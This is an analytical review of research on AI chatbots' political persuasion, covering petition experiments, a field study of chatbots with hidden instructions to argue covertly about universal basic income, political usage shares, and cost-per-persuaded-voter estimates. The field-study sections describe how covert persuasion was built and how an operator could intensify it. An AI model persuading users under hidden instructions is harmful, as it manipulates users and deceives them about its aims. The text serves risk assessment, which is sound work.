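In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured what people did, rather than survey answers such as a stated vote. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, AI models tried to persuade people to sign one of several real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, voting reform and the treatment of pigs. The models had instructions not to reveal this aim. A control group talked with an AI about something non-political, such as recycling. To count as having signed, a participant had to enter a name and email address, which went to the organization behind the petition.

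After conversations that lasted seven minutes on average, the AI raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first, people also gave the organization about 8 pence more from their bonus payment. When they could switch money they had raised to another charity, they were 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave it with that organization. The researchers reviewed other randomized experiments on petitions and found these effects comparable to those of face-to-face canvassing and direct messages, and often larger.

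The conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. In the first experiment, telling the AI to give information about the issue nearly tripled its effect on support for the petition, from 0.07 to 0.20 standard deviations, but left its effect on signing about the same. In the second, Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight strategies. The information strategy was among the best at changing opinions and the worst at getting signatures, raising signing by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and letting the AI choose among all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

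The researchers also report almost no correlation between the two kinds of effect: 0.05 across the 15 versions of the AI in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because with 15 data points a measured correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, and the effects on signing varied too little to rank the strategies well. The results for the information prompt are more convincing because they directly compare randomly assigned groups of people.

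A further analysis suggests why the AI's effects on opinions and actions did not match. The AI mostly changed the opinions of people who did not already support the petition, and mostly got signatures from people who did. Lin and colleagues similarly found that, in the United States, chatbots promoting a candidate mainly changed the preferences of the other candidate's supporters, and raised the stated likelihood of voting among the promoted candidate's supporters by about 2 points. Among those not already certain to vote, the increase was 4 points for Trump supporters and 5 for Harris supporters. In Canada, neither chatbot had a clear average effect on the likelihood of voting.

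Counting only changed opinions misses votes from people who already agreed but would otherwise have stayed at home. Each of these votes changes the margin between two candidates by one, while winning over a rival's voter changes it by two.

The petition results don't show what share of opinions become votes. Participants could sign in a window that opened as soon as the conversation ended. A voter has to remember the argument for days or weeks, while the other side is also campaigning, and then make the effort to vote. The experiments show that a chatbot can get people to act immediately, which matters more for petitions and donations than for elections.

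### Why general elections are hard to move

Studies of ordinary campaigns suggest that chatbots' effects on votes will be small. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* estimates that advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. That estimate rests on a 2018 analysis of 49 field experiments, conducted by Joshua Kalla, one of the researchers behind the cost framework, and David Broockman. They found that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of about zero on candidate choice in American general elections. Contact early in a campaign sometimes had an effect, but it faded before election day. In 2020, Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck reported on 59 survey experiments with advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign. The effects were small for every kind of advertisement, audience and context they examined.

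The 59 survey experiments are the fairer comparison for the chatbots, because participants in both had to pay attention. Bailey and Torres report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (2025) that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points, roughly four times the average effect of advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. That comparison uses the chatbot's effect on the most movable group but the advertisements' average effect on all viewers. Averaged over everyone, each American chatbot moved preferences by about 1.4 points, roughly one and a half times as far as an advertisement, after about six minutes of conversation.

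Stated votes give a similar figure. The share of participants who said they would vote for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2.1 percentage points for Harris and 1.4 for Trump. By the more sensitive method, 50% and 63% of these changes, respectively, lasted for over a month. That comes to about one vote per hundred conversations, without adjusting for the difference between a survey and real life. The direct comparison at the follow-up showed a lasting effect on votes for Harris but none on votes for Trump.

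Zaller's theory helps explain why opinions of well-known candidates are hard to change. If people form an answer by averaging the considerations they have in mind, a new argument makes up a third of the total for someone who had two thoughts about a ballot question, but only about 2% for someone who had fifty about Trump. Opponents also respond in a real campaign, whereas participants in the experiments heard from one chatbot and no opponent replied. A referee for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* warned that inferring influence on an election from a shift of two or three points could be an overreach, particularly in prominent national contests with many competing messages.

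Chatbots would be an exception to this pattern if they could give even well-informed voters enough new information to change their minds. The American experiment tested this reasonably well, because the chatbot could search the web and respond to each person's concerns, and the effect was still small. Newer models might have a larger effect. The Canadian and Polish results are the best evidence that voters in a national election are not always hard to persuade, perhaps because some of the candidates were less familiar. Mark Carney and Karol Nawrocki had never held elected office before 2025.

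A campaign could also use a chatbot in a primary, a local race or a referendum, where fewer voters have settled opinions because they know less about the choices and often cannot rely on party labels. If the chatbot reached them in the last days before the vote, its effect would have less time to fade.

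## Measuring how many people are reached

Studies so far have measured effects on people who had a persuasive conversation with a chatbot, which most people outside a study may never do. Assessing the threat therefore requires a separate estimate of exposure, the share of people a persuasive message reaches.

Exposure can be the deciding factor in a message's impact because it varies far more than persuasiveness does. The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* concludes that an ordinary message with a huge audience generally has more impact than a highly persuasive message with an ordinary audience. This is consistent with results from earlier in the assessment. In Chen and colleagues' tests of newer models, the most persuasive combination of model and prompt had about twice the effect of the least persuasive. In the batch of Russian tweets that OpenAI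 described, one tweet got over 2,600 times as many views as another, although the same prompt produced both.

Multiplying reach by persuasiveness requires some care for chatbots. A glance at a tweet and a nine-minute conversation both count as exposure, but the conversation is a much larger dose. Greater persuasiveness can also reduce reach, since a company that makes its chatbot argue harder may change more minds per conversation but lose users.

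### Eight weeks of hidden arguments

The best evidence on exposure comes from the November 2026 field experiment by Velez and colleagues, who built their own chatbot service so they could secretly change its instructions. They emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 joined. The service looked and worked much like ChatGPT or Claude, with web search, file uploads and a voice mode. It ran on the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2 unless the user switched to Claude Sonnet 5. To make it easier to change chatbots, the researchers asked people who already used AI to bring a summary of their preferences from their usual one.

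Participants spent the first four weeks getting used to the chatbot through small paid tasks, such as planning a trip or checking a political claim. During this time, the chatbot did nothing to influence their opinions on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions attached. Their average trust in the chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 active users to three groups for eight weeks. A control group of 1,106 kept the unmodified chatbot. Another 632 kept it too, but had one openly persuasive conversation during the final survey. The remaining 1,422 got a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue about universal basic income. Participants in all three groups earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

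Velez and colleagues chose basic income to give hidden persuasion a good chance of working. Few Americans have firm opinions on it, and it comes up naturally in conversations about jobs, money or automation. They gave the chatbot hidden instructions to argue against each person's existing view in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only where the argument fitted. Another model checked each mention, and if one in a closing paragraph seemed forced, the system deleted that paragraph before the user saw it.

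The researchers expected nearly everyone in the hidden-persuasion group to encounter the topic at least once. After five weeks, only a third had. They then gave all three groups a daily economics story and suggested some economic topics on the home page, and the share rose to 60% by the end. They estimate that reaching that many people without these additions would have taken another 11 weeks. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of the hidden-persuasion group's conversations, or roughly twice per person in eight weeks.

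The table compares the hidden arguments with the one overt conversation. Both effects are measured against people who got no persuasion.

| Measure | Hidden, eight weeks | Overt, one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in opinion (points on a five-point scale) | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in a hypothetical vote on $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
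| Typical number of words on basic income per conversation | 54 | 212 |
| Chatbot seemed to be trying to persuade (standard deviations) | 0.13 | 1.55 |
| Chatbot seemed biased (standard deviations) | 0.12 | 1.28 |

The overt conversation changed opinions roughly ten times as much as eight weeks of hidden arguments did. The effect of the hidden arguments is also hard to distinguish from zero. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.000 to 0.069, and it counts as statistically significant because the researchers had planned to test only for movement in the intended direction. They detected no effect in any of the seven weekly surveys before the final one.

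### Rare openings and weak mentions

The hidden arguments may have had so little effect because few people received them, or because they did little to persuade those who did. The experiment allows a rough separation of the two. Among people who answered the final survey, assignment to the hidden instructions raised the share who had at least one conversation arguing the intended side by 51 percentage points. If those conversations had been as persuasive as the overt one, the average effect across the whole group would have been:

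**0.51 × 0.36 = 0.18 standard deviations**

The actual effect was less than a fifth of that. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives about 0.067 per person reached (0.068 in the researchers' more exact calculation). So limited reach cut the effect roughly in half, and weak arguments then cut the rest by about four-fifths. The division assumes that the instructions changed opinions only through such conversations. If mentions too hedged to count as arguments also changed some people's opinions, the effect per person reached was even smaller.

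Velez and colleagues emphasise that persuasive conversations are rare. Their view seems at odds with this result mostly because the two define exposure differently. The calculation counts a person as reached after a single passing argument. If it counted only people who had a sustained discussion of basic income, it would find far fewer, though each person's opinion might have shifted more. An assessor who uses an effect measured in full conversations should therefore count only full conversations when estimating reach.

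The hidden effect may look weaker partly because more time passed before it was measured. The researchers questioned people immediately after the overt conversation, but a hidden argument could have come weeks before the final survey. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for basic income in the last 24 hours, the hidden effect was 0.099 standard deviations, or 0.14 per person reached. That is about two-fifths of the overt effect. These people may differ from the rest in other ways, since the researchers didn't randomly assign who had a recent opening, but the effect fading over time probably explains part of the gap.

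A trial run with another topic suggests that secrecy itself was not the main problem, and that a chatbot could influence people without announcing its purpose when they were already discussing the subject. In July, before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. For some participants, it had hidden instructions to argue that social media is good for mental health, and for others it was instructed to be balanced. The hidden advocacy moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, five times as much as the hidden arguments about basic income later did. About 0.10 standard deviations remained after three weeks, but the effect was no longer detectable after nine.

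Both models could also persuade people. In a separate survey experiment with 1,000 people, one conversation about basic income moved opinions by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek V3.2 and by 0.82 with Claude Sonnet 5.

It is less clear whether more mentions would have helped. The researchers used each person's conversations from the first four weeks to predict how many openings they would provide. The third of participants predicted to provide the most had 1.87 persuasive conversations each, compared with 0.78 in the bottom third, yet the hidden arguments moved them no further. But if the total effect grew in proportion to the number of conversations, the top third would have moved only about 0.03 standard deviations further than the bottom third, and the test was too imprecise to detect such a small difference reliably.

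### Pushing harder

Mentions of basic income were scarce partly because the chatbot was cautious about raising it. Over the eight weeks, each participant had about 18 conversations in which a classifier predicted that the topic could come up, and the chatbot raised it in only 11% of them. A less cautious operator could get several times as many mentions from the same users and make each one longer.

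Users noticed even the cautious version. The hidden-persuasion group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them than the control group did. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it, by 0.11 standard deviations each. But they trusted it about as much as the control group did and sent about as many messages. The weekly payment gave them a reason to stay, so the experiment can't show how many would have left a commercial service.

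To estimate how much less people would like replies that argue more forcefully, Velez and colleagues took 437 real opening messages that had led the chatbot to mention basic income and generated new replies under the overt instructions. A model trained to predict people's preferences then scored both versions. The hidden version scored higher in 67% of all pairs, and in 80% of those where the overt reply mentioned basic income. These scores are predictions, not users' choices, but they fit the ratings in the table, where the overt conversation seemed about ten times as biased as the hidden one.

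A provider also has commercial reasons to avoid being caught secretly persuading users, and any such persuasion has to appear somewhere in the chatbot's answers. Outsiders could ask a chatbot the same questions repeatedly and check whether its answers become more political. A company that slanted answers across many topics, instead of pushing one policy, would reach more people but also give outsiders more slanted answers to find.

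### What the experiment leaves open

Persuasion was easier in the experiment than it would usually be, because of the issue chosen and because participants were paid to keep talking and saw suggested topics that created openings. Other subjects came up much less often on the same service. About 4.5% of conversations concerned everyday matters of money or work, 1.8% economic problems, 0.7% the war in Iran, 0.3% immigration and 0.04% abortion. People in the hidden-persuasion group had about 65 conversations each, so at these rates only about one person in five would have raised immigration at all in eight weeks. Hidden persuasion on immigration would have far fewer openings and would also meet firmer opinions.

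In other respects, a determined company could do more than Velez and colleagues, who changed only the system prompt. It could train its model to persuade, which the levers study found can increase the effect, or make the chatbot search for and cite slanted sources. People may also trust a chatbot they have used for years more than one they have used for four weeks. Finally, the participants knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material, and warnings of that kind weakened persuasion in Orchinik and Rand's experiments.

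Fewer than one in a thousand of the people invited joined the study, and those who stayed long enough to be assigned to a group were more politically active and more Democratic than the average voter. About 83% had voted in 2024, compared with 72% of all registered voters in the three states. The researchers cancelled a survey planned for four weeks after the last one because the effect of hidden persuasion was so small. It is therefore unknown how long the effect of either kind of persuasion lasted.

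The result is therefore good evidence that one discreet change to a chatbot's instructions has little persuasive effect on a single issue, but much weaker evidence about what a company could achieve with years of use, special training and less concern about being caught.

The 0.034 is an average over everyone assigned to the hidden instructions, including people for whom the topic never came up. A vote estimate should therefore multiply it by all users of the chatbot, because counting only those who encounter the argument would adjust for limited reach twice. If 1.5 million of a state's voters used a chatbot with such instructions, and the effect on a ballot measure was the one percentage point estimated for basic income, the measure would gain or lose 15,000 votes, enough to decide a very close contest. But the confidence interval for that estimate runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the true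 effect could be zero.

### How often people raise politics themselves

A chatbot has its best chance to persuade when users bring up politics on their own. The most direct evidence on how often they do comes from Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), which analysed a sample of 250,000 conversations with Claude from late September 2026. It found that 0.51% of American conversations were about elections or voting, and that people asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01%, or one in 10,000. They asked much more often for information, such as a candidate's position on an issue.

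These shares rose steeply as the election approached. On Election Day, more than 5% of American conversations in Anthropic's consumer app were about elections or voting, about ten times the September share (Anthropic, *Looking back on the 2026 midterms*, 2026). The next table compares these figures with earlier ones from Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024*, a count from the service that Velez and colleagues ran, and an independent analysis of Claude data from the spring.

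| Period | Kind of conversation | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Election-related, all Anthropic products | Under 0.5% |
| Weeks before the 2024 election | Election-related, all Anthropic products | Just over 1% |
| April–May 2026 | Politics and public record, US Claude users | About 0.5% |
| August–September 2026 | Midterms, service run by Velez and colleagues | 0.74% |
| Late September 2026 | Elections or voting, US Claude users | 0.51% |
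| Late September 2026 | Politics, public policy or social issues, US Claude users | 5.75% |
| Election Day 2026 | Elections or voting, US Claude users | Over 5% |
| Election Day 2026 | Politics in a broad sense, US Claude users | About 10% |

The September share is more than ten times larger under a definition of politics that includes every conversation touching on public policy or social issues. That definition includes requests for help with a government service, which may offer little chance to influence a vote.

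Counting errors are also hard to find. For the September figures, Anthropic used a tool called Anthropic Insights. Claude answers a question about every conversation in a sample, and the tool groups the answers into categories. Anthropic acknowledges, in an account of a trial with outside researchers, that a poorly worded question can put conversations into misleading categories. Nobody reads the underlying conversations, which protects privacy but makes such mistakes hard to catch.

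The spring analysis, *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, was published by the newsletter Free Systems and was independent of Anthropic, though it used data the company had released. It found that politics and public record ranked 66th out of 189 topics, level with home furnishing. Nearly half of these conversations produced an explanation, and only 3% ended in advice or a recommendation. Since these conversations made up half a percent of the total, that 3% is 0.015% of all conversations. This is close to the 0.01% that Anthropic later found for voting advice, although the categories differ.

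Free Systems also used the timing of primary elections to test whether elections increase political use. In eight states with primaries in May, the political share rose from about 0.4% in April to 0.5% in May, while it barely changed in 22 states that voted later. Free Systems estimates that the primaries increased the share by about 20%. Eight states is a small number, but chance is an unlikely explanation because only two of 210 topics had a larger relative rise in those states. The newsletter also made a prediction, which it described as crude, that politics would reach about 0.7% of conversations in November. The Election Day figure was far higher, partly because it covers a single day and Anthropic defined the category differently.

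### Shares of conversations and shares of people

Survey estimates of how many people use AI for election information vary widely. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026), a November article by researchers at Princeton, cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 8% of American adults had used AI for this purpose and a survey by the National Conference on Citizenship (NCoC) and the Carter Center in which 40% had. The article attributes the gap to differences in how the question was asked.

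Even the lower figure is compatible with the small share of conversations. A person who has ten conversations a week, 0.51% of them about elections, has about one election conversation every 20 weeks. If every user were like this, nearly all of them could truthfully report having used AI for election information within the past year. But a few people probably have many such conversations and most have none, so an assessor needs usage data to estimate how many conversations a chatbot could influence and surveys to estimate how many people those conversations might involve.

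Neither number includes everyone who reads political answers from AI. The Princeton researchers note that 65% of Americans say they at least sometimes see AI summaries in search results, which appear whether or not the person wants them. These summaries are probably less persuasive than a conversation, but they also reach people who would never talk to a chatbot.

People who ask chatbots about their ballots may already have decided how to vote in the main contests. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. He already had clear principles. He usually votes for Republicans, but not those in Trump's Make America Great Again movement. Other voters told NPR they used chatbots to compare candidates for governor or to research minor races with little news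 coverage.

Velez and colleagues argue that people who bring up politics with a chatbot are likely to be the most politically engaged, and that their attitudes tend to be the hardest to change. This is more reassuring for presidential and Senate races than for the rest of the ballot, because a person who follows the Senate closely may know nothing about the candidates for county judge. Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask Claude for help deciding in lower-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures, so users seem to ask for advice mostly where their opinions are weakest. Lin and colleagues measured large effects on a Massachusetts ballot question, which suggests that a slanted answer could matter more in these contests.

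### Small shares of large numbers

Even a tiny share of chatbot conversations can amount to a large number of them. Free Systems compares this to the argument over Facebook, whose executives often pointed out that politics made up only about 6% of what users saw. Many people believed that a service with billions of users could influence elections through even a small part of its activity.

Suppose 100 million Americans each have ten conversations a week with a popular chatbot, for a total of a billion. At the September rates, 5.1 million of these would be about elections or voting, and 100,000 would include a request for a voting recommendation. If the chatbot secretly favoured one side and changed the decision of one in ten people who asked for a recommendation, it would change 10,000 votes a week. These votes would rarely decide an election if they were spread over the whole country, but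 they might if they were concentrated in a few local races.

The same hypothetical users would have about 143 million conversations on an average day. If 5% of their conversations on Election Day were about elections, that would be over 7 million, more than in the entire September week. Many people would only want to know where to vote, and some would already have voted. But if a conversation that morning changed someone's opinion, the effect would have little time to fade before they voted.

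### The case for calm

Felix Simon, an Oxford researcher who studies AI's effects on society, argued in September 2026 that fears of mass persuasion go beyond the evidence (*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*). He accepts that chatbots persuade people in experiments, but calls this the "easy" part. He says that getting someone's attention is harder, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. He expects these obstacles to limit both harmful and beneficial persuasion for the foreseeable future.

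Simon had given more detailed reasons in an earlier piece, *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*. He pointed out that the participants in the main experiments were paid to talk with chatbots. Outside the experiments, political messages compete for attention with everything else people could read or watch. People are sceptical of political messages in general, and they avoid or discount information they disagree with, as they already do with politicians and news media they distrust.

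The experiment by Velez and colleagues supports his point about attention, since four in ten people never encountered the hidden topic despite eight weeks of paid use. It also partly supports his point about discounting, because people became slightly warier of a chatbot that argued with them. His argument is most convincing for campaigns that have to find an audience, such as those that text voters. It is less convincing for a chatbot that people choose to consult about their ballots, because they have already given it their attention and asked it what they should know.

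Economist Karthik Tadepalli's question is why such a powerful technology has left so little trace.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency can use a persuader better than the best humans, its effects should be visible by now, and he finds no evidence of them. This absence of evidence counts against very large effects, but less against small ones. Without a control group, nobody would notice a shift of one percentage point in an election, and a covert campaign would try to leave no evidence.

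The main reply to both writers is that use is growing. Election-related activity was just over 1% of Claude's use in the weeks before the 2024 election, and over 5% of American conversations on Election Day 2026. That comparison exaggerates the growth, because the earlier figure averages several weeks and covers all of Anthropic's products, including those that businesses build into their own software. But Anthropic reports that more people used Claude during the 2026 midterms than during any previous American election, so the number of political conversations would have grown even if their share had not.

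Velez and colleagues also found that passing remarks have little persuasive effect, an obstacle that greater use of chatbots doesn't remove. Greater use matters most where users ask directly about a candidate or a ballot measure, because those questions invite a long discussion of the subject. Such questions are most common just before a vote, so an assessor who relied on the September figures would have underestimated their share of conversations on Election Day by a factor of about ten.

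## Calculating the cost of a persuaded voter

A company with a popular chatbot already has people's attention, but a campaign that wants voters to talk with its own political chatbot has to buy it. The threat from such a campaign depends on what that attention costs, and on whether the same money would change more minds if the campaign spent it on advertisements. Chen and colleagues compared the two with a single division:

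**cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person ÷ probability that this changes the person's position**

If reaching someone costs $1 and one person in 20 changes position, each changed position costs $20.

### The published estimate

For advertising, Chen and colleagues used non-skippable YouTube advertisements, which people must watch in full before their chosen video starts. They work much like television advertisements, but their prices are easier to find out. Campaign practitioners estimated that 1,000 views cost about $50 in the 2024 election cycle, or 5 cents each. In the first of the 2025 experiments, the teacher's video still had an effect of about 5 percentage points after five weeks. The researchers assumed that only 1% of this effect would survive outside a study, so the advertisement would persuade one viewer in 2,000:

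**$0.05 ÷ (0.05 × 0.01) = $100**

For chatbots, they tried three ways of finding people to talk to and calculated the cost per conversation for each. They used the same lasting effect of 5 points without discounting it, so one conversation in 20 changes a position. The costs in the table include about 5 cents per conversation for inference, the computing needed to run the model.

| How people were recruited | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
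|---|---|---|
| Advertisements on Meta, no reward | $3.68 | $74 |
| Advertisements on Meta, $1 reward | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |

By this estimate, from the preprint of May 2025, chatbots are a quarter to a half cheaper than advertisements. The version published in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* in 2026 hardly differs, so it still describes the chatbots and prices of early 2025. Hedrih reports its range as $48 to $75 for chatbots, with the same $100 for traditional methods.

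The 5-point effect needs checking, because doubling it would halve every cost. The preprint's text presents it as the effect on support for lower college fees, but the appendix lists lasting effects on that question of 6.9 points for the chatbot and 7.0 for the video, and smaller effects on two related questions. The averages across all three questions are 5.3 and 4.9, so 5 is a fair summary. With the figures for college fees alone, the advertisement would cost $71 per persuaded voter and the conversations $35 to $53. The 95% confidence interval for the chatbot's 6.9-point effect runs from about 3.8 to 10 points, which puts the cost of persuading someone through Prolific between $24 and $63.

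The cost also depends on the issue. The chatbot's immediate effect on opinions about restroom access was only 6 points. If that effect faded at the same rate as the one in the first experiment, the conversations would cost roughly $100 to $160 per persuaded voter.

### Finding people to talk to

In their first recruitment trial, which ran for five days in February 2025, Chen and colleagues spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements that invited people to talk with a chatbot. The advertisements reached 14,523 accounts and led to 650 clicks, but only 55 people typed anything to the chatbot. The advertising therefore cost $3.63 per person who did, or $3.68 including the cost of running the chatbot. With so few conversations, chance could easily have made this figure a quarter lower or a third higher.

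In March, they offered a $1 gift card for having a conversation. They spent $96.35 on advertisements, which 8,253 people saw, and $168 on gift cards. Of the 248 people who took part, 59% typed nothing and so saw only the chatbot's opening line, which introduced the topic and asked for their thoughts but made no argument. The other 102 made at least one statement, and 73 of them made at least two. At least 66 of the 168 gift cards therefore went to people who typed nothing.

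The cost of $2.64 per conversation counts all 102 conversations. Counting only the 73 with at least two statements raises the cost to $3.67 per conversation and $73 per persuaded voter. A campaign could probably lower this cost by paying only people who talked. If the researchers had paid only the people in those 73 conversations, each conversation would have cost about $2.37.

The calculation counts someone who types one sentence to a chatbot on Meta as having had the full conversation from the experiment, in which participants typically wrote about 100 words. Chen and colleagues compared the transcripts and found that people recruited through Meta were less willing to engage. The chatbot's effect on them is probably smaller, which would make the true cost per persuaded voter higher. The Prolific estimate is more reliable, because a campaign that paid Prolific members to talk with a chatbot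 would be doing almost exactly what the researchers did.

### The survey of experts

Chen and colleagues asked 17 academics and campaign practitioners to estimate how much of an advertisement's effect would remain in a real campaign, and 12 replied. The researchers described a video that had raised support for an immigration policy by 16 percentage points immediately after people watched it. They asked what share of that effect would remain one day later if a real campaign showed the video as a non-skippable YouTube advertisement. An answer of 10%, for example, meant a real-world effect of 1.6 points.

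Specialists disagreed widely about the most important number in the calculation. Their answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%.

Chen and colleagues used the lowest answer because real campaigns often have minimal effects and experts tend to be overconfident when they estimate persuasiveness. They call this choice conservative, but they also call the resulting effect of 0.05 points their "best guess". The choice is conservative only in that it avoids underestimating chatbots, since a weak advertisement makes a chatbot look better by comparison. That is a reasonable precaution when assessing a risk, but less reasonable when predicting what a campaign would pay.

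Other evidence cannot show which answer is right. A discount factor of 1% implies a real effect of 0.05 percentage points, and a factor of 14% implies 0.7 points. Both effects are consistent with the estimate in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that advertising shifts vote choices by less than one point.

The experts' answers also fit the calculation imperfectly. They estimated how much of the immediate effect would remain after one day, but the researchers applied that factor to the effect after five weeks, so they may have counted the first day's fading twice. The experts were also judging a three-minute video, while the $50 is what campaigns pay for ordinary 30- or 60-second advertisements.

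### Changing the discount factor

With a price of 5 cents per view and a lasting effect of 5 points, the cost of persuading someone with an advertisement depends only on the discount factor *d*:

**$0.05 ÷ (0.05 × d) = $1 ÷ d**

If *d* is 14%, the experts' median, the advertisement costs about $7 per persuaded voter instead of $100. A chatbot whose effect is not discounted costs $48 to $74. The two methods cost the same when *d* equals the price of a view divided by the price of a conversation, which is 1.4% for the most expensive conversations ($0.05 ÷ $3.68) and 2.1% for the cheapest ($0.05 ÷ $2.39). The advertisement is therefore cheaper if more than about 2% of its effect survives in real life.

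The next table shows how the comparison changes under other assumptions. The first row comes from Chen and colleagues, and the other rows are new calculations from their inputs.

| Assumption | Advertisement | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Published estimate: 1% of the advertisement's effect survives, all of the chatbot's | $100 | $48–74 |
| 14% of the advertisement's effect survives, all of the chatbot's | $7 | $48–74 |
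| 60% of the advertisement's effect survives, all of the chatbot's | $2 | $48–74 |
| 14% of both effects survives | $7 | $341–526 |
| Published estimate, but the chatbot's effect is half as large again | $100 | $32–49 |
| 14% of both survives, and the chatbot's effect is half as large again | $7 | $228–350 |

If both methods are discounted equally, the discount factor cancels out and the advertisement is 48 to 74 times cheaper, because a view costs 5 cents and a conversation costs $2.39 to $3.68. The chatbot's advantage in the published estimate therefore comes entirely from discounting the two methods differently.

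Some difference is justified. Advertisements lose much of their effect in real life because people look away or think about something else. Someone who chooses to talk with a chatbot has given it some attention, and the price of a conversation already includes the cost of inviting people who ignored the invitation. Applying the experts' 14% to chatbots would therefore count some of that loss twice. But the people who answer a real campaign's invitation may be harder to persuade than paid participants, and they will also hear the other side. The right factor for chatbots is probably between 14% and 100%, and Chen and colleagues say future research should estimate it better.

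Even with the cheapest conversations, the chatbot matches or beats the advertisement's cost per persuaded voter only if the share of its effect that lasts is at least 48 times the advertisement's share. If 1% of the advertisement's effect lasts, 48% of the chatbot's must last, which is possible. If 14% of the advertisement's effect lasts, the chatbot can't match it, because a conversation would have to cost about 36 cents even if all of the chatbot's effect lasted.

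### Advertising prices

The $50 price is also at the high end. According to Google's data, 1,000 non-skippable views cost $2.70 to $8.10. At those prices, an advertisement costs $5 to $16 per persuaded voter even with the 1% discount factor, which is less than any of the chatbot methods.

Chen and colleagues compared advertisements at election prices with conversations at off-season prices. They had a good reason to prefer the higher price for advertisements, since campaigns compete for advertising space before a major election, but they recruited people for the conversations on Meta in February and March 2025, when no national election was near. If Meta's advertising prices doubled before an election, the conversations without a reward would cost $7.31 each, or $146 per persuaded voter. With the $1 reward, the cost per persuaded voter would rise only from $53 to $72, because most of the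 spending is on gift cards.

### How many people each method could persuade

A method can be cheap and still persuade few people. Chen and colleagues estimated how far each method could scale. The total costs in the table were calculated for this report from their prices.

| Method | Possible audience | Persuaded voters | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 110,000 American users | 5,500 | $0.26 million |
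| Meta advertisements with a $1 reward | 130 million adults, about 1.1 million conversations | 57,000 | $4.2 million |
| One month of YouTube advertisements | 42 million viewers | 21,000 | $2.1 million |

For Prolific, the estimate is that talking with all 110,000 users would change the positions of 5% of them, or about 5,500 people. That is very few for a national campaign. If the 110,000 users were spread evenly, each congressional district would have about 250 of them, and talking with every one would change about 13 positions.

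For Meta, the researchers scaled up the 73 longer conversations from 8,253 people to 130 million people, about half of American adults. This gives 1.15 million conversations, 5% of which is about 57,000. These 57,000 would cost about $73 each, more than the earlier figure of $53, because this estimate uses a stricter definition of a conversation.

The estimate also extrapolates from a tiny trial to an audience nearly 16,000 times larger. Chen and colleagues warn that the result may be an upper limit, because people respond more readily to universities than to other organizations. A campaign would also have to reach people who rarely click on advertisements.

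The researchers concluded that advertising is much easier to scale, but their totals don't clearly show this, since the Meta estimate is nearly three times the YouTube one. The Meta campaign covers half of all adults, while a campaign could run new YouTube advertisements every month. The discount factor matters even more. If 14% of both the advertisement's effect and the chatbot's effect survived, a month on YouTube would persuade 294,000 people and the Meta campaign would persuade about 8,000.

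### What counts as a vote

In their calculation, Chen and colleagues use "vote" to mean a net change of one person's answer to a policy question, five weeks after a conversation or video. They also write of "persuaded voters", but they measured neither votes nor persuaded voters.

If the same share of changed answers became votes for both methods, both costs would rise a lot, but by the same proportion, so the comparison would stay the same. In the 2024 presidential experiment by Lin and colleagues, a chatbot produced roughly one lasting change in stated vote per hundred conversations. At that rate, the conversations priced here would cost $239 to $368 per vote, even before allowing for weaker effects outside an experiment.

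The cost also depends on how long before the election a campaign talks to voters. Hackenburg and colleagues found that about 14% of AI's effect remained after five to ten months. (This only coincidentally matches the experts' 14%, which concerns the difference between a study and real life.) If the immediate effect of about 13 points in the first experiment faded that much, a campaign that talked to voters that early would pay about $130 to $200 for each answer that was still changed on election day.

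### What has changed since 2025

Chatbots now do better against advertisements. In the August 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, the chatbots' effect on opinions about college fees was 50% larger than an advertisement's. If the lasting effects differ by the same ratio, a chatbot's lasting effect rises from 5 to 7.5 points and the cost per persuaded voter falls to between $32 and $49. The advertisement is still cheaper if more than about 3% of its effect lasts. The researchers did not question participants again, so nobody knows whether the newer chatbots' lead lasts.

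Cheaper computing makes much less difference, although *Tailored Truths* (2025) predicts that falling costs will put AI persuasion within reach of small political groups, for instance in local council elections. Inference is only 1% to 2% of the cost of the conversations that Chen and colleagues paid for, so making it free would save $1 per persuaded voter. Newer chatbots write two to three times as much per conversation, but tripling the cost of inference would add only $2. *Tailored Truths* also notes that turnout in local council elections is only about 15%. A few votes can therefore decide the result, but if the people a chatbot persuades turn out at that rate, the cost rises from $48 per changed answer to $320 per actual vote.

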